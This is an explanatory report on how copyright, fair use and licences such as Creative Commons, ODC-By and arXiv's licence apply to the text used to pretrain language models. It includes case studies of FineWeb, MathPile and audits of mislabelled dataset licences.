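# Copyright and licences in the text used to pretrain language models, and the fair-use case for using it

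## What rights does copyright give over text, and which of them does training touch?

A language model is a computer program that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Developers train it on a pretraining corpus, which can contain trillions of words from web pages, books, scientific papers and computer code. People wrote nearly all of that text, and copyright covers most of it. Some copyright owners let anyone reuse their work on certain conditions, but most have given no permission. Dozens of lawsuits in the United States are about whether developers may use the text anyway, and the answer there depends largely on a doctrine called fair use.

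### What copyright covers

In the United States, copyright begins when an author fixes an original work in some lasting form, such as paper or a hard disk. A work is original if the author created it independently and with at least a little creativity, so a long forum post qualifies as readily as a novel. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Basics*, the author need not register the work or, since March 1989, put a copyright notice on it. For works created since 1978, the usual term is the author's life plus seventy years. The web dates from around 1990, so no copyright in text that a named author first wrote for it has yet expired.

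Copyright protects only the expression in a text. Facts, ideas, methods and discoveries are free for anyone to use, as are titles and short phrases. A newspaper may take the magnitude and death toll of an earthquake from a rival's report, but not the reporter's paragraphs. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann's *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), which applies American copyright law to each stage of building a generative AI system, adds that protection can be thick or thin. It is thinner where the subject leaves a writer few creative choices, because copyright then covers fewer aspects of the work.

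Within those limits, the owner holds several exclusive rights. The most important for text are reproduction (making copies), adaptation (making derivative works, such as a translation or an abridgement) and distribution of copies to the public. The owner also controls public performance and display. Someone who only owns a copy of a book has none of these rights.

An author who posts an essay where anyone can read it keeps the copyright. AI developers often describe their training text as "publicly available", but the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a study of training, warns that this does not mean "authorized". Nor does it mean "public domain", the term for text that no copyright covers. The Office's example is the Pile, an open dataset that several developers have used. It contained Wikipedia and Books3, both of which anyone with an internet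 connection could download. Wikipedia's text is often under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and sharing on the same terms, while Books3 was a set of 196,640 books from an unauthorised file-sharing source.

In *Fourth Estate Public Benefit Corp. v. Wall-Street.com, LLC* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the owner of an American work cannot sue for infringement until the Copyright Office has acted on the application to register it. The owner can then recover damages for earlier infringement too. Owners of foreign works can sue without registering. An owner who registers before the infringement begins, or within three months of publication, can claim statutory damages, a sum that the court sets without proof of actual loss. Justia's *Copyright Registration Under the Law* gives the maximum as $150,000, plus attorneys' fees. Under the Copyright Act, that maximum applies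 per work and only to wilful infringement. Owners who register later can recover only their actual losses and the infringer's profits.

The registration rules favour book publishers over people who write for the web. A blogger who registers her posts only after learning that a crawler copied them can sue, but she would have to prove how much money she lost, which may be very little. A publisher that registers its books on release can seek statutory damages for each one that was copied.

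### Licences, exceptions, terms of use and dataset licences

A licence is permission from the copyright owner to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid. It may carry conditions, and it may end. The dispute in *Fourth Estate* began when a news website that had licensed articles from a news organisation cancelled the agreement but left the articles online, according to Stanford's 2019 case summary.

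An exception comes from the law itself, so the user needs nobody's permission. Sections 107 to 122 of the American statute contain these exceptions, and fair use is the best known. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the most common open licences, says its licences apply only where copyright law requires permission. If fair use covers a developer's copying, the developer needs no licence and cannot break the conditions of one. If fair use fails, the developer's next defence is the licence, so its conditions matter.

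Terms of use, by contrast, are a contract that a website's operator, who may own none of the text, offers to visitors. An operator could forbid visitors to scrape an 1850 novel that is out of copyright, and a visitor who agreed and then scraped it could be liable for breach of contract but not for copyright infringement. A forum's operator can welcome crawlers but cannot sign away rights that the forum's members have kept. Contract law also determines whether someone who runs a crawler has accepted terms they never clicked on.

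The licence that a compiler attaches to a dataset can also cause confusion. A collection can have its own copyright if the compiler showed some originality in selecting or arranging the contents, but, as Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann explain, that copyright is separate from any copyright in the works inside. The compiler can license the selection, but this doesn't change who owns the essays and articles in it.

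Research papers often pass over this distinction. *CORTEX* (2026), which describes a method for organising web text for training, states in its "Data License" note that the raw data came from Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web. It adds that Common Crawl offers its datasets free for any purpose, including commercial use. This is an accurate account of Common Crawl's terms, but those terms don't affect the rights of the people who wrote the pages.

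Compilers also build datasets from other datasets. The Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models together with their training data, reports in *Olmo 3* (2025) that it took scientific papers from a dataset called Proof-Pile-2, whose compilers had taken them from another called RedPajama. Each compiler could license its own contribution, but needed the owners' permission to license the papers.

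### From web page to model

*Olmo 3* is also one of the fullest public accounts of how a developer turns web pages into a model. The process is ordinary, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes the same sequence of extraction, filtering and deduplication for Common Crawl pages up to October 2025, as part of a training run on 20.7 trillion tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). The table shows where these steps involve a copyright owner's rights.

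| Step | What happens to the text | Right it touches |
|---|---|---|
| Download | A crawler saves the page, and the developer saves the crawler's archive | Reproduction |
| Text extraction | Software writes the words to a new file without menus and layout | Reproduction, possibly adaptation |
| Filtering and deduplication | Software writes out smaller versions of the collection | Reproduction, possibly adaptation |
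| Tokenising | Software converts the words into numbers | Reproduction |
| Training | Processors load the text in batches and adjust the model | Reproduction, if the copies last long enough |
| Storage | The developer keeps the corpus for later models | Reproduction, with each further copy |
| Release of the corpus | The developer lets others download the text | Reproduction and distribution |
| Release of the weights | The developer publishes the numbers that make up the model | Reproduction and distribution, if the weights retain protected text |
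| Output | The model generates text for a user | Reproduction or adaptation, if the result is close to a protected work |

The Allen Institute started with 104 Common Crawl snapshots containing 252.6 billion documents. It also ran its own crawler, which collected 238 million academic PDFs. The crawler did not bypass paywalls, and it obeyed robots.txt, the file in which a site lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Saving each PDF was still reproduction, though these limits may count in the institute's favour elsewhere in a legal analysis.

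Filters for spam, adult content, odd lengths, repetition and languages other than English cut the web collection to 38.8 billion documents. Removing exact copies then left 12.8 billion, removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and cutting long repeated passages, such as page headers and footers, left 9.7 billion. The institute therefore copied and then discarded more than 240 billion documents. The U.S. Copyright Office takes the view that deleting a copy later has no effect on whether making it infringed. An owner whose essay is missing from a finished corpus may therefore still have a claim over the download.

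Cleaning can also strip out authors' names and copyright notices. Section 1202 of the copyright statute separately restricts removing such information. Meta stated in a 2025 court filing that it had removed this information from training data, along with other repetitive text, to improve its models' performance. The Copyright Office left its analysis of section 1202 for a later report.

Before training, the developer decides how much of each source to use, which often adds copies back. The Allen Institute had 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and put 152 billion into its final mix, so the average page appears more than four times. The full mix had 5.93 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from the web.

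Tokenising replaces each word or word fragment with a number from a fixed list, and software can turn the numbers back into the text. The statute's definition of a copy includes one that people can read only "with the aid of a machine or device", so a file of tokens fits it about as well as a compressed file does.

During training, the model predicts each token from the ones before it. Software then adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make the token that actually came next slightly more likely. The text has to be in a computer's memory while this happens, and American law is unsettled on whether such a brief copy counts. Under the statute, the work must stay there for "more than transitory duration". In *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer* (1993), a federal appeals court held that software loaded into memory counted because it stayed there long enough for a technician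 to diagnose faults. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), another appeals court held that a television stream did not count because it passed through a buffer in pieces that lasted no more than 1.2 seconds.

*Olmo 3* reports training speeds that give a rough idea of how long a machine holds each piece of text. The model reads text in stretches of up to 8,192 tokens. At the published rates per processor, that many tokens take about 4.2 seconds for the larger version of the model and 1.1 seconds for the smaller. These times are approximate, since a machine may load text early or handle several stretches at once. Still, it would be odd if the reproduction right covered the larger model's training but not the smaller one's. The point matters little in practice, because the developer already has lasting copies of the same text on disk.

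Most commercial developers do not release their training corpus. The Allen Institute publishes its training mixes so that other researchers can check and reuse them. Publishing a corpus touches the distribution right, so it creates a legal risk that keeping the corpus secret avoids. Whether releasing a model's weights also touches that right is harder to answer, because it depends on memorisation, meaning how much recoverable training text the model retains.

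Few dispute that the early steps involve the kind of copying that copyright regulates. Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann concluded in 2023 that every stage involves a potentially infringing reproduction, and most of those who commented on acquisition and curation for the U.S. Copyright Office's study agreed or did not contest the point. The Office issued the study as a "pre-publication version" in May 2025, and the law firm Perkins Coie notes that the head of the Office, Shira Perlmutter, lost her job the next day. The study does not bind the courts. Its status hardly matters to whether downloading makes copies, but it matters more to fair use, where the Office's views are contested.

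### The four factors of fair use

Copying that touches an exclusive right is lawful if a licence or an exception covers it. Most developers have no licence for most of their text, so they rely on fair use. The doctrine came from judges, and Congress wrote it into section 107 of the copyright statute in 1976. That section, part of the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, mentions criticism, news reporting, teaching, scholarship and research as examples of purposes that may qualify. It then tells courts to consider four factors:

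1. What the user is doing with the work, and whether the use is commercial or for non-profit education.
2. What kind of work it is. Creative works generally get more protection here than factual ones.
3. How much of the work the user took, and how important that part was.
4. What the use does to the market for the work, or to its value.

A magazine critic who quotes three paragraphs of a new novel to argue that the prose is bad would almost certainly win on fair use. Her purpose is criticism, which favours her, although the magazine is a business. The novel is highly creative, which counts against her, but she took only a tiny part of it. Nobody will read the review in place of the book, and courts do not count sales lost because the review persuaded readers that the book is bad. If she instead printed the whole last chapter under a short introduction, the third and fourth factors would weigh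 heavily against her, and calling the piece a review would help her much less.

Courts have no formula for combining the factors. The House of Representatives committee that reported on the 1976 bill called fair use an "equitable rule of reason" and wrote that no general definition was possible. Courts therefore decide each case on its own facts, and the same copying can be fair for one purpose and unfair for another.

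In a copyright case, the owner must first show a valid copyright and the copying of original parts of the work. Fair use is an affirmative defence, which means the party that did the copying must prove it. If the evidence on fair use as a whole is evenly balanced, the copier loses.

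## What licences do scraped web text and preprints carry?

Most of the text in a typical pretraining corpus comes from web pages and has no licence, because the pages' owners rarely grant one. The rest tends to come from a few large sources with different terms, such as Wikipedia and arXiv, a server for preprints (scientific papers that authors post publicly, usually before peer review). Dataset compilers often label the finished dataset with a single licence, which can misrepresent the permissions that apply to the individual texts.

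### Web pages, wikis, government text and old books

Most web pages are under copyright with all rights reserved, including food blogs, product descriptions and local newspaper archives. In the Common Crawl mailing list thread *Datasheet, copyright, or privacy information for Common Crawl?*, Morris (2022) replied that the authors hold copyright in the vast majority of the data. He added that some pages carry Creative Commons licences and that people have built smaller datasets by filtering for them. This filtering needs care because a Creative Commons badge may apply only to a photograph on the page.

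Wikipedia and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, are the best-known exceptions. Their contributors keep the copyright in what they write and license it under CC BY-SA, which allows commercial use but requires anyone who reuses the text to give credit and to share any adaptations on the same terms. Stack Exchange posts carry version 2.5, 3.0 or 4.0 of the licence, depending on when the author wrote them.

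American copyright does not protect text that federal employees write as part of their jobs, so anyone in the United States can copy a Census Bureau study. The rule does not cover reports by outside contractors, and state and foreign governments can own copyright in much of what they publish. A filter that kept every page with a ".gov" address would therefore let in some protected text.

Whether a book is still in copyright depends mainly on its age. As of 2026, American copyright has expired in every book published before 1931, and in many published between 1931 and 1963 because their owners didn't renew it. Checking renewals takes work, and a library's catalogue may not be enough to establish a book's status. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a cautious approach to scans from the Biodiversity Heritage Library, a large collection of life-sciences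 texts. The compilers took documents whose catalogue entries listed an acceptable licence. They left out those marked "No known copyright restrictions as determined by scanning institution" until they could find out how thoroughly the institutions had checked.

### What the label on FineWeb covers

Common Crawl supplies most of the web text in public corpora and does not rely on licences from the people whose pages it archives. In a blog post on copyright reform, it endorses the view that a "right to read" should include a "right to mine", and argues that copyright has never regulated reading itself. Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an older page, bars users from republishing crawled data unless fair use allows it and requires them to respect the terms of the sites in the crawl.

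Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts models and datasets, made the English-language corpus FineWeb by filtering Common Crawl's archive. The *FineWeb Datasheet* lists the corpus's licence as the Open Data Commons Attribution License (ODC-By) version 1.0 and adds that Common Crawl's terms also apply. *FineWeb*, the company's account of how it built the corpus, calls the licence "permissive".

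Open Data Commons, which publishes ODC-By, summarises the licence as permission to copy, use and adapt a database in exchange for credit. The full licence covers rights over the database as a whole, but not rights over its individual contents. Besides copyright in the selection and arrangement of the contents, the European Union has a separate right that protects the compiler's investment in a database.

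The datasheet includes a sample document that Common Crawl saved on 15 October 2021, describing a dessert of peanut-flavoured cream on top of jam. A developer who copies that passage into a pretraining corpus has Hugging Face's permission to use FineWeb and Common Crawl's permission to use its archive. The person who wrote the passage has not given permission to any of the three. If fair use does not cover the copying, the developer needs the writer's permission, which ODC-By cannot provide.

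Some compilers state in the licence notice itself that the licence does not cover the underlying text. HPLT (2023), a European project that builds web corpora, declares that it does not own any of the text it extracted. It applies CC0, a Creative Commons tool for giving up rights, only to "the actual packaging". This notice has much the same legal effect on the pages as FineWeb's, but readers are less likely to misunderstand it.

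HPLT also asks owners to report text that they want removed. Hugging Face removed specific domains from FineWeb after a cease-and-desist notice, according to the dataset's changelog (Hugging Face, 2024). Such a removal affects only future downloads, and developers may already have copies of the earlier version.

### The licences on arXiv papers

Anyone can read the papers on arXiv for free, but permission to reuse them depends on the licence that authors choose when they submit. arXiv's *submission agreement* offers six options. Wang and Zhang, in *Governing Knowledge Reuse through Research Infrastructure*, calculated how often authors chose each one in 2019.

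| Licence | What it lets a third party do | Share of 2019 submissions |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv's non-exclusive licence | Nothing beyond reading the paper on arXiv | 92.1% |
| CC BY 4.0 | Copy, adapt and use commercially, with credit | 3.4% |
| CC BY-SA 4.0 | As CC BY, but adaptations must carry the same or a compatible licence | 0.7% |
| CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | As CC BY-SA, but for non-commercial purposes only | 2.1% |
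| CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 | Share unaltered copies for non-commercial purposes, with credit | Not yet available |
| CC0 1.0 | Anything, without conditions | 0.9% |

Under arXiv's own licence, the submitter gives arXiv permanent, non-exclusive permission to distribute the paper, so the author can still license it to others. The permission covers only arXiv, which cannot pass reuse rights on to a model developer. Fair use and other exceptions still apply, so *Open Science in Software Engineering* (2019) is right about the licence but overstates the law when it concludes that, in theory, people may do nothing with such a paper except read it.

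A developer who wants permission has to ask the copyright owner, who may no longer be the author. *Open Science in Software Engineering* explains that traditional journals usually demand either the copyright or exclusive distribution rights. A CC BY licence can conflict with that demand because it irrevocably allows anyone to use the work commercially. The paper therefore recommends arXiv's licence to authors who are certain to publish in such a journal. Many researchers whose papers are in the 92.1% may have been protecting a future journal deal and had no particular view about reuse by machines.

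People often call arXiv's own licence the default, and it used to be first on the menu. On 9 November 2020, arXiv moved it to the end of the main list, put CC BY first and added CC BY-NC-ND. It also said that it encouraged authors to choose a liberal licence. Wang and Zhang compared papers from the 90 days before this change with papers from the 90 days after. They used only the 49,677 papers with a single version, to avoid counting licences that authors had picked when revising a paper. They estimate that the share under CC BY or CC BY-SA jumped by 27.8 percentage points from a baseline of 5.8%, which would put it at about a third just after the change. Authors could still pick any option, so many probably had only a weak preference about reuse.

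The share of openly licensed papers is lower across arXiv as a whole, because most of its roughly three million papers predate the new licence menu. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* reported in January 2025 that about 15% of all arXiv papers had a licence that would allow their use in an open training dataset. Creative Commons put the share under CC BY alone at about 18% in mid-2024, but that figure also covers three other preprint servers, bioRxiv, medRxiv and Research Square. arXiv still states on its help page, *Reuse Requests*, that the "overwhelming majority" of papers are under its own licence.

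The same page explains that arXiv does not own the copyright in any of the papers. It directs people who want to harvest full texts to arXiv's bulk-download service and terms, so arXiv helps them obtain the papers without licensing the contents. Its search interface for software does not report licences, but a separate metadata feed does. A developer can therefore filter by licence, though the result will contain some errors:

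- The public metadata give one licence per paper, while an author can choose a new one for each version. Someone who downloaded the first version may be looking at the licence for the third.
- Authors who want a Creative Commons licence that is not on the menu have to select arXiv's licence and name the other one in the paper. The metadata then make the paper look more restricted than it is.
- Papers from 1991 to 2003 have an assumed licence, which *Reuse Requests* describes as functionally equivalent to arXiv's current one.

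### How wrong labels arise and spread

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first large audit of dataset licences. Legal and machine-learning experts examined 44 popular collections made up of 1,858 datasets. These were fine-tuning datasets, which developers use after pretraining to teach a model to follow instructions, so the error rates they found may not hold for pretraining corpora. For each dataset, annotators gathered the licences reported on three websites and in the dataset's documentation, then looked for one that the creators had applied to the data itself. If they found several, they classified the dataset by the strictest.

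Hugging Face listed no licence for 69% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 70% and GitHub for 72%. After their search, the annotators still had no licence for about 31%. They judged that Hugging Face made the terms look more permissive than they were for 27% of the datasets, Papers with Code for 16% and GitHub for 29%.

Those last figures combine several kinds of error. They include restricted datasets for which the website showed no licence, and datasets labelled for commercial use for which the annotators could find no licence from the creators. The most serious error is a label that allows commercial use of data whose creators had restricted it to non-commercial or academic use. In the audit, 122 datasets on Hugging Face, or 6.6%, had this error. That count depends on a debatable choice, because Mahari and colleagues treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output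 to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence.

Many of the errors arose because people who uploaded datasets saw a licence on the accompanying code in a GitHub repository and assumed that it covered the data too. Such a mistake can spread without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose a researcher scrapes news articles and publishes them with her scraping software, which she puts under the MIT licence, a short permissive software licence. Someone else uploads the articles to Hugging Face and lists their licence as "MIT". A third person, searching for permissive datasets, adds the articles to a larger corpus and releases it under ODC-By. A company trains a model on that corpus and releases the model under its own terms. An app developer who checks the model's licence won't learn from it that the training data included newspaper articles.

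*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Books3, the unauthorised collection of books in the Pile, circulated under an MIT label although the books' copyright holders had granted no rights. Companies then trained models on it, including Meta's LLaMA, and released them under their own licences.

Repeating a false licence label does not make it valid. Under American law, honestly believing the label does not excuse copying, though it can reduce the damages.

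Jewitt and colleagues call this pattern "license laundering". They traced 232,270 chains, each consisting of a dataset on Hugging Face, a model trained on it and an application on GitHub that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. When the dataset had none, the model still had a definite licence 88.8% of the time. A few popular datasets caused most of the problem. The Pile, which has no declared licence, reached 2,139 applications.

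Restrictions also disappeared when every label was present. A dataset's ShareAlike terms remained at the application stage in only 739 of 15,678 cases (4.7%). Permissive terms remained in 95.1%, though partly because developers tend to give their own software a permissive licence anyway.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, found that 35.5% of the steps from model to application replaced restrictive terms with permissive ones. Permissive licences also have conditions, such as including the licence text and a copyright notice. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that 96.5% of the datasets it checked lacked the required licence text.

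These audits are good evidence that labels are unreliable, but they cannot show how often anyone broke the law. *Don't Trust the Label* compares labels and does not examine the underlying rights. Publishers declare training data for just 7.1% of models on Hugging Face, and the paper covers only popular models among these. Omitting a ShareAlike label from a model breaches the licence only if the licence applied to the model, which is disputed.

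The audits also differ on how to treat a dataset with no licence. Mahari and colleagues suggest that developers can often consider it commercially usable because its creators imposed no conditions, depending on the country and the developer's tolerance for risk. Jewitt and colleagues treat it as data with all rights reserved, which is closer to the law, because an owner who says nothing keeps every right. Mahari and colleagues' view may describe what developers do in practice, and some creators who left out a licence probably meant to let others use their work.

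### MathPile: one label on six sources

MathPile is a corpus for improving the mathematical ability of language models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) describe its contents in unusual detail and say they released it under CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. The table shows its six parts and the terms the paper lists for them.

| Part | Documents | Share of tokens | Terms listed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 343,830 | 88.1% | CC BY, CC BY-SA, CC BY-NC-SA "and others" |
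| Web pages | 75,142 | 6.5% | Common Crawl's terms of use and the licence of C4, another web dataset |
| Stack Exchange | 433,751 | 2.7% | CC BY-SA |
| Textbooks and lecture notes | 3,979 | 2.0% | CC BY, CC BY-SA, CC BY-NC-SA "and others" |
| Wikipedia | 22,795 | 0.6% | CC BY-SA |
| ProofWiki, a wiki of mathematical proofs | 23,839 | 0.1% | CC BY-SA |

Most of the corpus falls under "and others". Wang and colleagues chose arXiv papers by subject and kept those with source files, and their description of the selection doesn't mention filtering by licence. If these papers resemble arXiv as a whole, only about 52,000 of them have a licence open enough for an open dataset, and most of the other 290,000 or so are under arXiv's own licence.

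Under the MathPile paper's own rule, a source's licence applies wherever it is stricter than CC BY-NC-SA. arXiv's licence is stricter because it gives third parties no reuse rights, so the CC BY-NC-SA label probably does not apply to most of MathPile. A user would have difficulty telling which documents it does apply to, because the datasheet mentions metadata such as language scores and file paths but not a licence for each document.

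About four fifths of the "textbooks" are machine-written. Wang and colleagues downloaded 38 school textbooks, 369 college textbooks and 467 sets of lecture notes or handouts, added 3,889 machine-written documents in the style of textbooks, and then removed 783 duplicates, most of them machine-written. American copyright does not protect text without a human author, so there may be nothing to license in the machine-written documents. The human-written books can be protected, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not get explicit consent from each author.

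The web portion has the same problem as FineWeb, because the terms in the table come from the compilers of the archives. Classifying documents by the archive they came from can also hide a licence that does exist. The MathPile paper's example of a Common Crawl document is a question about optimisation software, followed by "Browse other questions tagged optimization". It appears to be a Stack Exchange page, which would put the question and answers under CC BY-SA, but MathPile lists it under Common Crawl's terms because it came through Common Crawl.

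Cleaning removed further evidence of licences. Wang and colleagues deleted a standard footer from the Wikipedia articles. It begins "This article is issued from Wikipedia. The text is", and in offline copies of Wikipedia it goes on to name the licence. The metadata still include each article's title, so a careful user could trace the article to its source. They also cut the textbooks' prefaces and acknowledgements, where open textbooks often credit contributors and sometimes explain their terms.

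The paper's ethics statement says the compilers "strictly adhered" to the licensing requirements of every source. It also acknowledges possible copyright issues and relies on fair use for copyrighted and non-commercially licensed material, on the grounds that the project promotes research and education. These two positions are hard to reconcile. If the fair-use defence fails, the compilers' offer to remove material when an owner objects would limit future harm but would not make the earlier copying lawful.

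MathPile's non-commercial label still has some legal effect. Wang and colleagues can allow non-commercial use of whatever they own in the dataset and ask for credit. This may include the selection of documents and any original notes or descriptions they wrote. They cannot license other people's arXiv papers or cancel permissions that the original authors have already given. Wikipedia's contributors license their articles directly to every recipient under CC BY-SA, which allows commercial use, so a company could use the copies in MathPile commercially. Most of the arXiv papers would remain unlicensed even for a university that followed MathPile's non-commercial terms.

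## When do Creative Commons conditions bind someone who trains a model?

Even when a developer knows the correct licence for every document in a corpus, a Creative Commons licence binds the developer only where copyright law requires permission. The current version, 4.0, states this explicitly for any use that an exception covers: "You do not need to comply with its terms and conditions."

A blogger can rely on this clause when she quotes two sentences of a CC BY-NC article to criticise them. Because fair use already allows the quotation, she may run advertising on her page and leave out the licence notice. If fair use also covers training, a developer who trains a model on the article does not have to meet the licence's conditions either.

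Exceptions cover particular uses, though, not everything a developer does with a text. Fair use might cover the copies a company makes for training but not the release of its corpus for public download. Creative Commons' issue brief *Copyright & Generative AI Training* (2026) notes that how a developer acquired and stored the data may affect the result. Which exceptions apply also depends on the country. Spichtinger, who studies open science, points out that the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining can displace Creative Commons conditions just as fair use can.

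### What triggers each condition

If a developer does need the licence, three of the four possible terms apply only when the developer shares the material, which means providing it to the public in a way that needs the owner's permission. A company that copies all of Wikipedia onto its own servers does not share it unless it makes the copy public, for example by posting it on Hugging Face.

Attribution (BY) applies to anyone who shares the work, changed or unchanged. They must keep the author's name, the copyright notice and the link to the original, if the author supplied them. They must also name the licence and say whether they changed the text. They can do this in any reasonable way, so the publisher of a corpus could put the credits in a metadata field or on a linked page.

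ShareAlike (SA) applies to anyone who shares adapted material, meaning a new work that they derived from the original in a way that needs copyright permission. They must release it under the same licence, a later version of it, or one that Creative Commons lists as compatible. Someone who publishes a French translation of a Wikipedia article must therefore let others copy and sell the translation. NoDerivatives (ND) forbids sharing adapted material. Under version 4.0, a researcher may translate an ND paper for her own use but may not post the translation.

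Preparing a corpus probably creates little adapted material. Version 4.0 lets users make the technical changes needed to put a work into another format, and those changes alone never produce adapted material under its terms. Removing a page's menus and converting its words into tokens both look like such changes. Whether a model's weights are adapted material is harder to decide and depends on how much of the training text they contain.

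The NonCommercial (NC) condition limits the permission itself, so it applies to private copying as well as sharing. The licence permits only uses that are "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". This test concerns the purpose of the use, not the kind of organisation, so a university that trains a model to sell it would fail, and a company could pass with a charitable project. The word "primarily" makes it arguable whether a company passes if it gives a model away to attract customers to its paid products.

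In *Great Minds v. FedEx Office* (2018), a federal appeals court ruled that FedEx could charge school districts to photocopy mathematics materials under CC BY-NC-SA without breaching the licence's NonCommercial term. The publisher had argued that FedEx was making commercial use of the materials, but the court found that FedEx was copying on behalf of schools whose own use was non-commercial. By the same reasoning, a university could probably rent a cloud company's processors to train on NC text.

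Anyone who breaks the terms loses the licence automatically. Under version 4.0, they regain it if they correct the breach within 30 days of discovering it, and otherwise only if the owner expressly reinstates it. For example, a company might publish a corpus of Wikipedia articles without credits in March and discover the mistake on 1 June. If it adds the credits by the end of June, it regains the licence, though the contributors can still seek a remedy for the earlier months. If it does nothing, it would need the contributors to reinstate the licence, and an article may have hundreds of them. Versions 2.5 and 3.0, which still cover many older Stack Exchange posts, have no grace period.

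Someone who loses the licence may infringe copyright by copying the work further. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), a federal appeals court held that an open-source licence's attribution terms were conditions on the permission to copy. Someone who ignored them could therefore be liable for copyright infringement, not only for breach of contract.

### Creative Commons' two answers for developers

In its May 2025 primer on model training, Creative Commons first describes a cautious approach for developers who want to follow the licences even where the law may not require it, and warns that this will probably lead to "overcompliance". It then analyses when the law does require compliance.

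| Term | Cautious route | When the law requires compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Link to the source of the training dataset and, where the system retrieves documents, to the work behind each answer | When the developer publicly shares the work or an adaptation |
| ShareAlike | Use the same licence for any model or output that is based on the text and shared publicly | When the developer publicly shares an adaptation |
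| NonCommercial | Avoid commercial gain at every stage, from copying the data to sharing the model | Whenever the use needs copyright permission |
| NoDerivatives | Leave the text out of training | When the developer publicly shares an adaptation |

The cautious route differs most from the licence terms for NoDerivatives (ND) papers. A developer who takes that route discards all of them, even though version 4.0 allows people to make adaptations in private. A company that never releases its model would therefore discard papers that the licence may well allow it to train on.

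The cautious route also fails when a developer combines text under incompatible licences. A publicly shared model trained on both CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC-SA text would have to carry both licences, but the first allows commercial use of adaptations and the second forbids it. The developer would have to drop one source or train separate models. Ordinary pretraining corpora combine far more sources, so few developers could follow the route in full.

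The legal analysis is less demanding but harder to apply in advance. According to the primer, the only way at present to find out whether a model has memorised a work is to look for outputs substantially similar to it. A developer may therefore not know before publishing a model whether doing so would share any licensed text.

### A Wikipedia article and an MIT course page

A company might want to train a paid chatbot on two texts about eigenvalues, a Wikipedia article under CC BY-SA and a page of course notes that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology publishes on MIT OpenCourseWare under CC BY-NC-SA. A university might want to train a model on the same texts for a noncommercial study.

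| Text and user | An exception covers the use | No exception, and the user shares nothing | No exception, and the user shares the text or an adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia article, company | No conditions | Allowed, with nothing further to do | Allowed with credit; an adaptation must be under CC BY-SA or a compatible licence |
| Wikipedia article, university | No conditions | Allowed, with nothing further to do | Allowed with credit; an adaptation must be under CC BY-SA or a compatible licence |
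| MIT page, company | No conditions | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| MIT page, university | No conditions | Allowed | Allowed for non-commercial purposes with credit; an adaptation must be under CC BY-NC-SA |

Even if the company lost its fair-use argument, it could still train on the Wikipedia article, because CC BY-SA permits commercial copying and its conditions apply only when the text is shared. Training on private servers doesn't share it. The conditions would matter if the company published its corpus, or if its chatbot gave a user a long passage from the article. The user would then receive Wikipedia's text without the credit that the licence requires.

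The MIT page's licence does not permit copying for a paid product, so without an exception the company infringes copyright as soon as it downloads the page. Crediting MIT or keeping the model secret would not change that. The company would have to buy a separate licence or leave the page out.

The university may use both texts for its study. If it later sells the model to a company, the sale is a new, commercial use. Whether the sale needs permission for the MIT page depends on whether the weights contain protected text from it. An owner might also argue that the university planned the sale from the start, in which case the original training may have been commercial too.

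Fair use therefore matters much more to commercial developers for text under non-commercial (NC) licences than for Wikipedia. It matters most for ordinary web pages, which have no licence that developers could rely on instead.

### The missing reciprocity

Many people who contribute to open projects expect something in return. ShareAlike licences require anyone who builds on the shared work to share the result too. *Share Alike and ML*, a legal report on machine learning and these licences, says many open projects rely on this mechanism to prevent misappropriation. A Wikipedia editor might not mind a publisher selling her articles if the publisher's improvements stay free for everyone. But if training is fair use, a company can train a chatbot on the same articles, charge people to use it, and give back neither credit nor improvements.

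Creative Commons accepts much of this complaint. In *Why CC Signals* (2025), it acknowledged that many creators were "feeling betrayed" and had begun to restrict access to their work, and it feared that people would eventually stop sharing in public. One response has been to choose stricter licences. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science research, now recommends CC BY-NC-ND, according to Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026), which describes the choice as a means of control.

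Creative Commons argues that choosing a restrictive licence to stop AI training mostly hurts people. In the announcement of its primer *Understanding CC Licenses and AI Training* (2025), it reasons that copyright often permits training, so the licence does little to stop it but can prevent uses the author would welcome. For example, if a computer scientist picks CC BY-NC-ND, a lecturer in Peru is not allowed to post a Spanish translation of the paper for her students, but a company with a good fair-use defence can still train on it.

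In September 2026, Creative Commons reviewed its advice to authors and kept it. It announced the result in *Guidance on Using CC Licenses in an AI Ecosystem* and acknowledged that readers might be surprised by how little had changed. The summary, *CC License Guidance*, still recommends the most flexible licence that meets an author's goals, while accepting that some cases call for a stricter one. Creative Commons also warns authors there that the only guaranteed way to keep a work out of AI is not to share it.

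This advice is sound if courts accept fair use for most training. If they reject it, the choice of licence matters, because CC BY would give a company permission to train and CC BY-NC would not. An author who chooses NC to prevent training is relying on courts to reject fair use, and limits what other people can do with the work whatever the courts decide. The 2026 guidance leaves some room for this possibility, saying that a stricter licence "may" limit human reuse without preventing AI use, whereas the 2025 announcement said without qualification that stricter licensing was ineffective against training.

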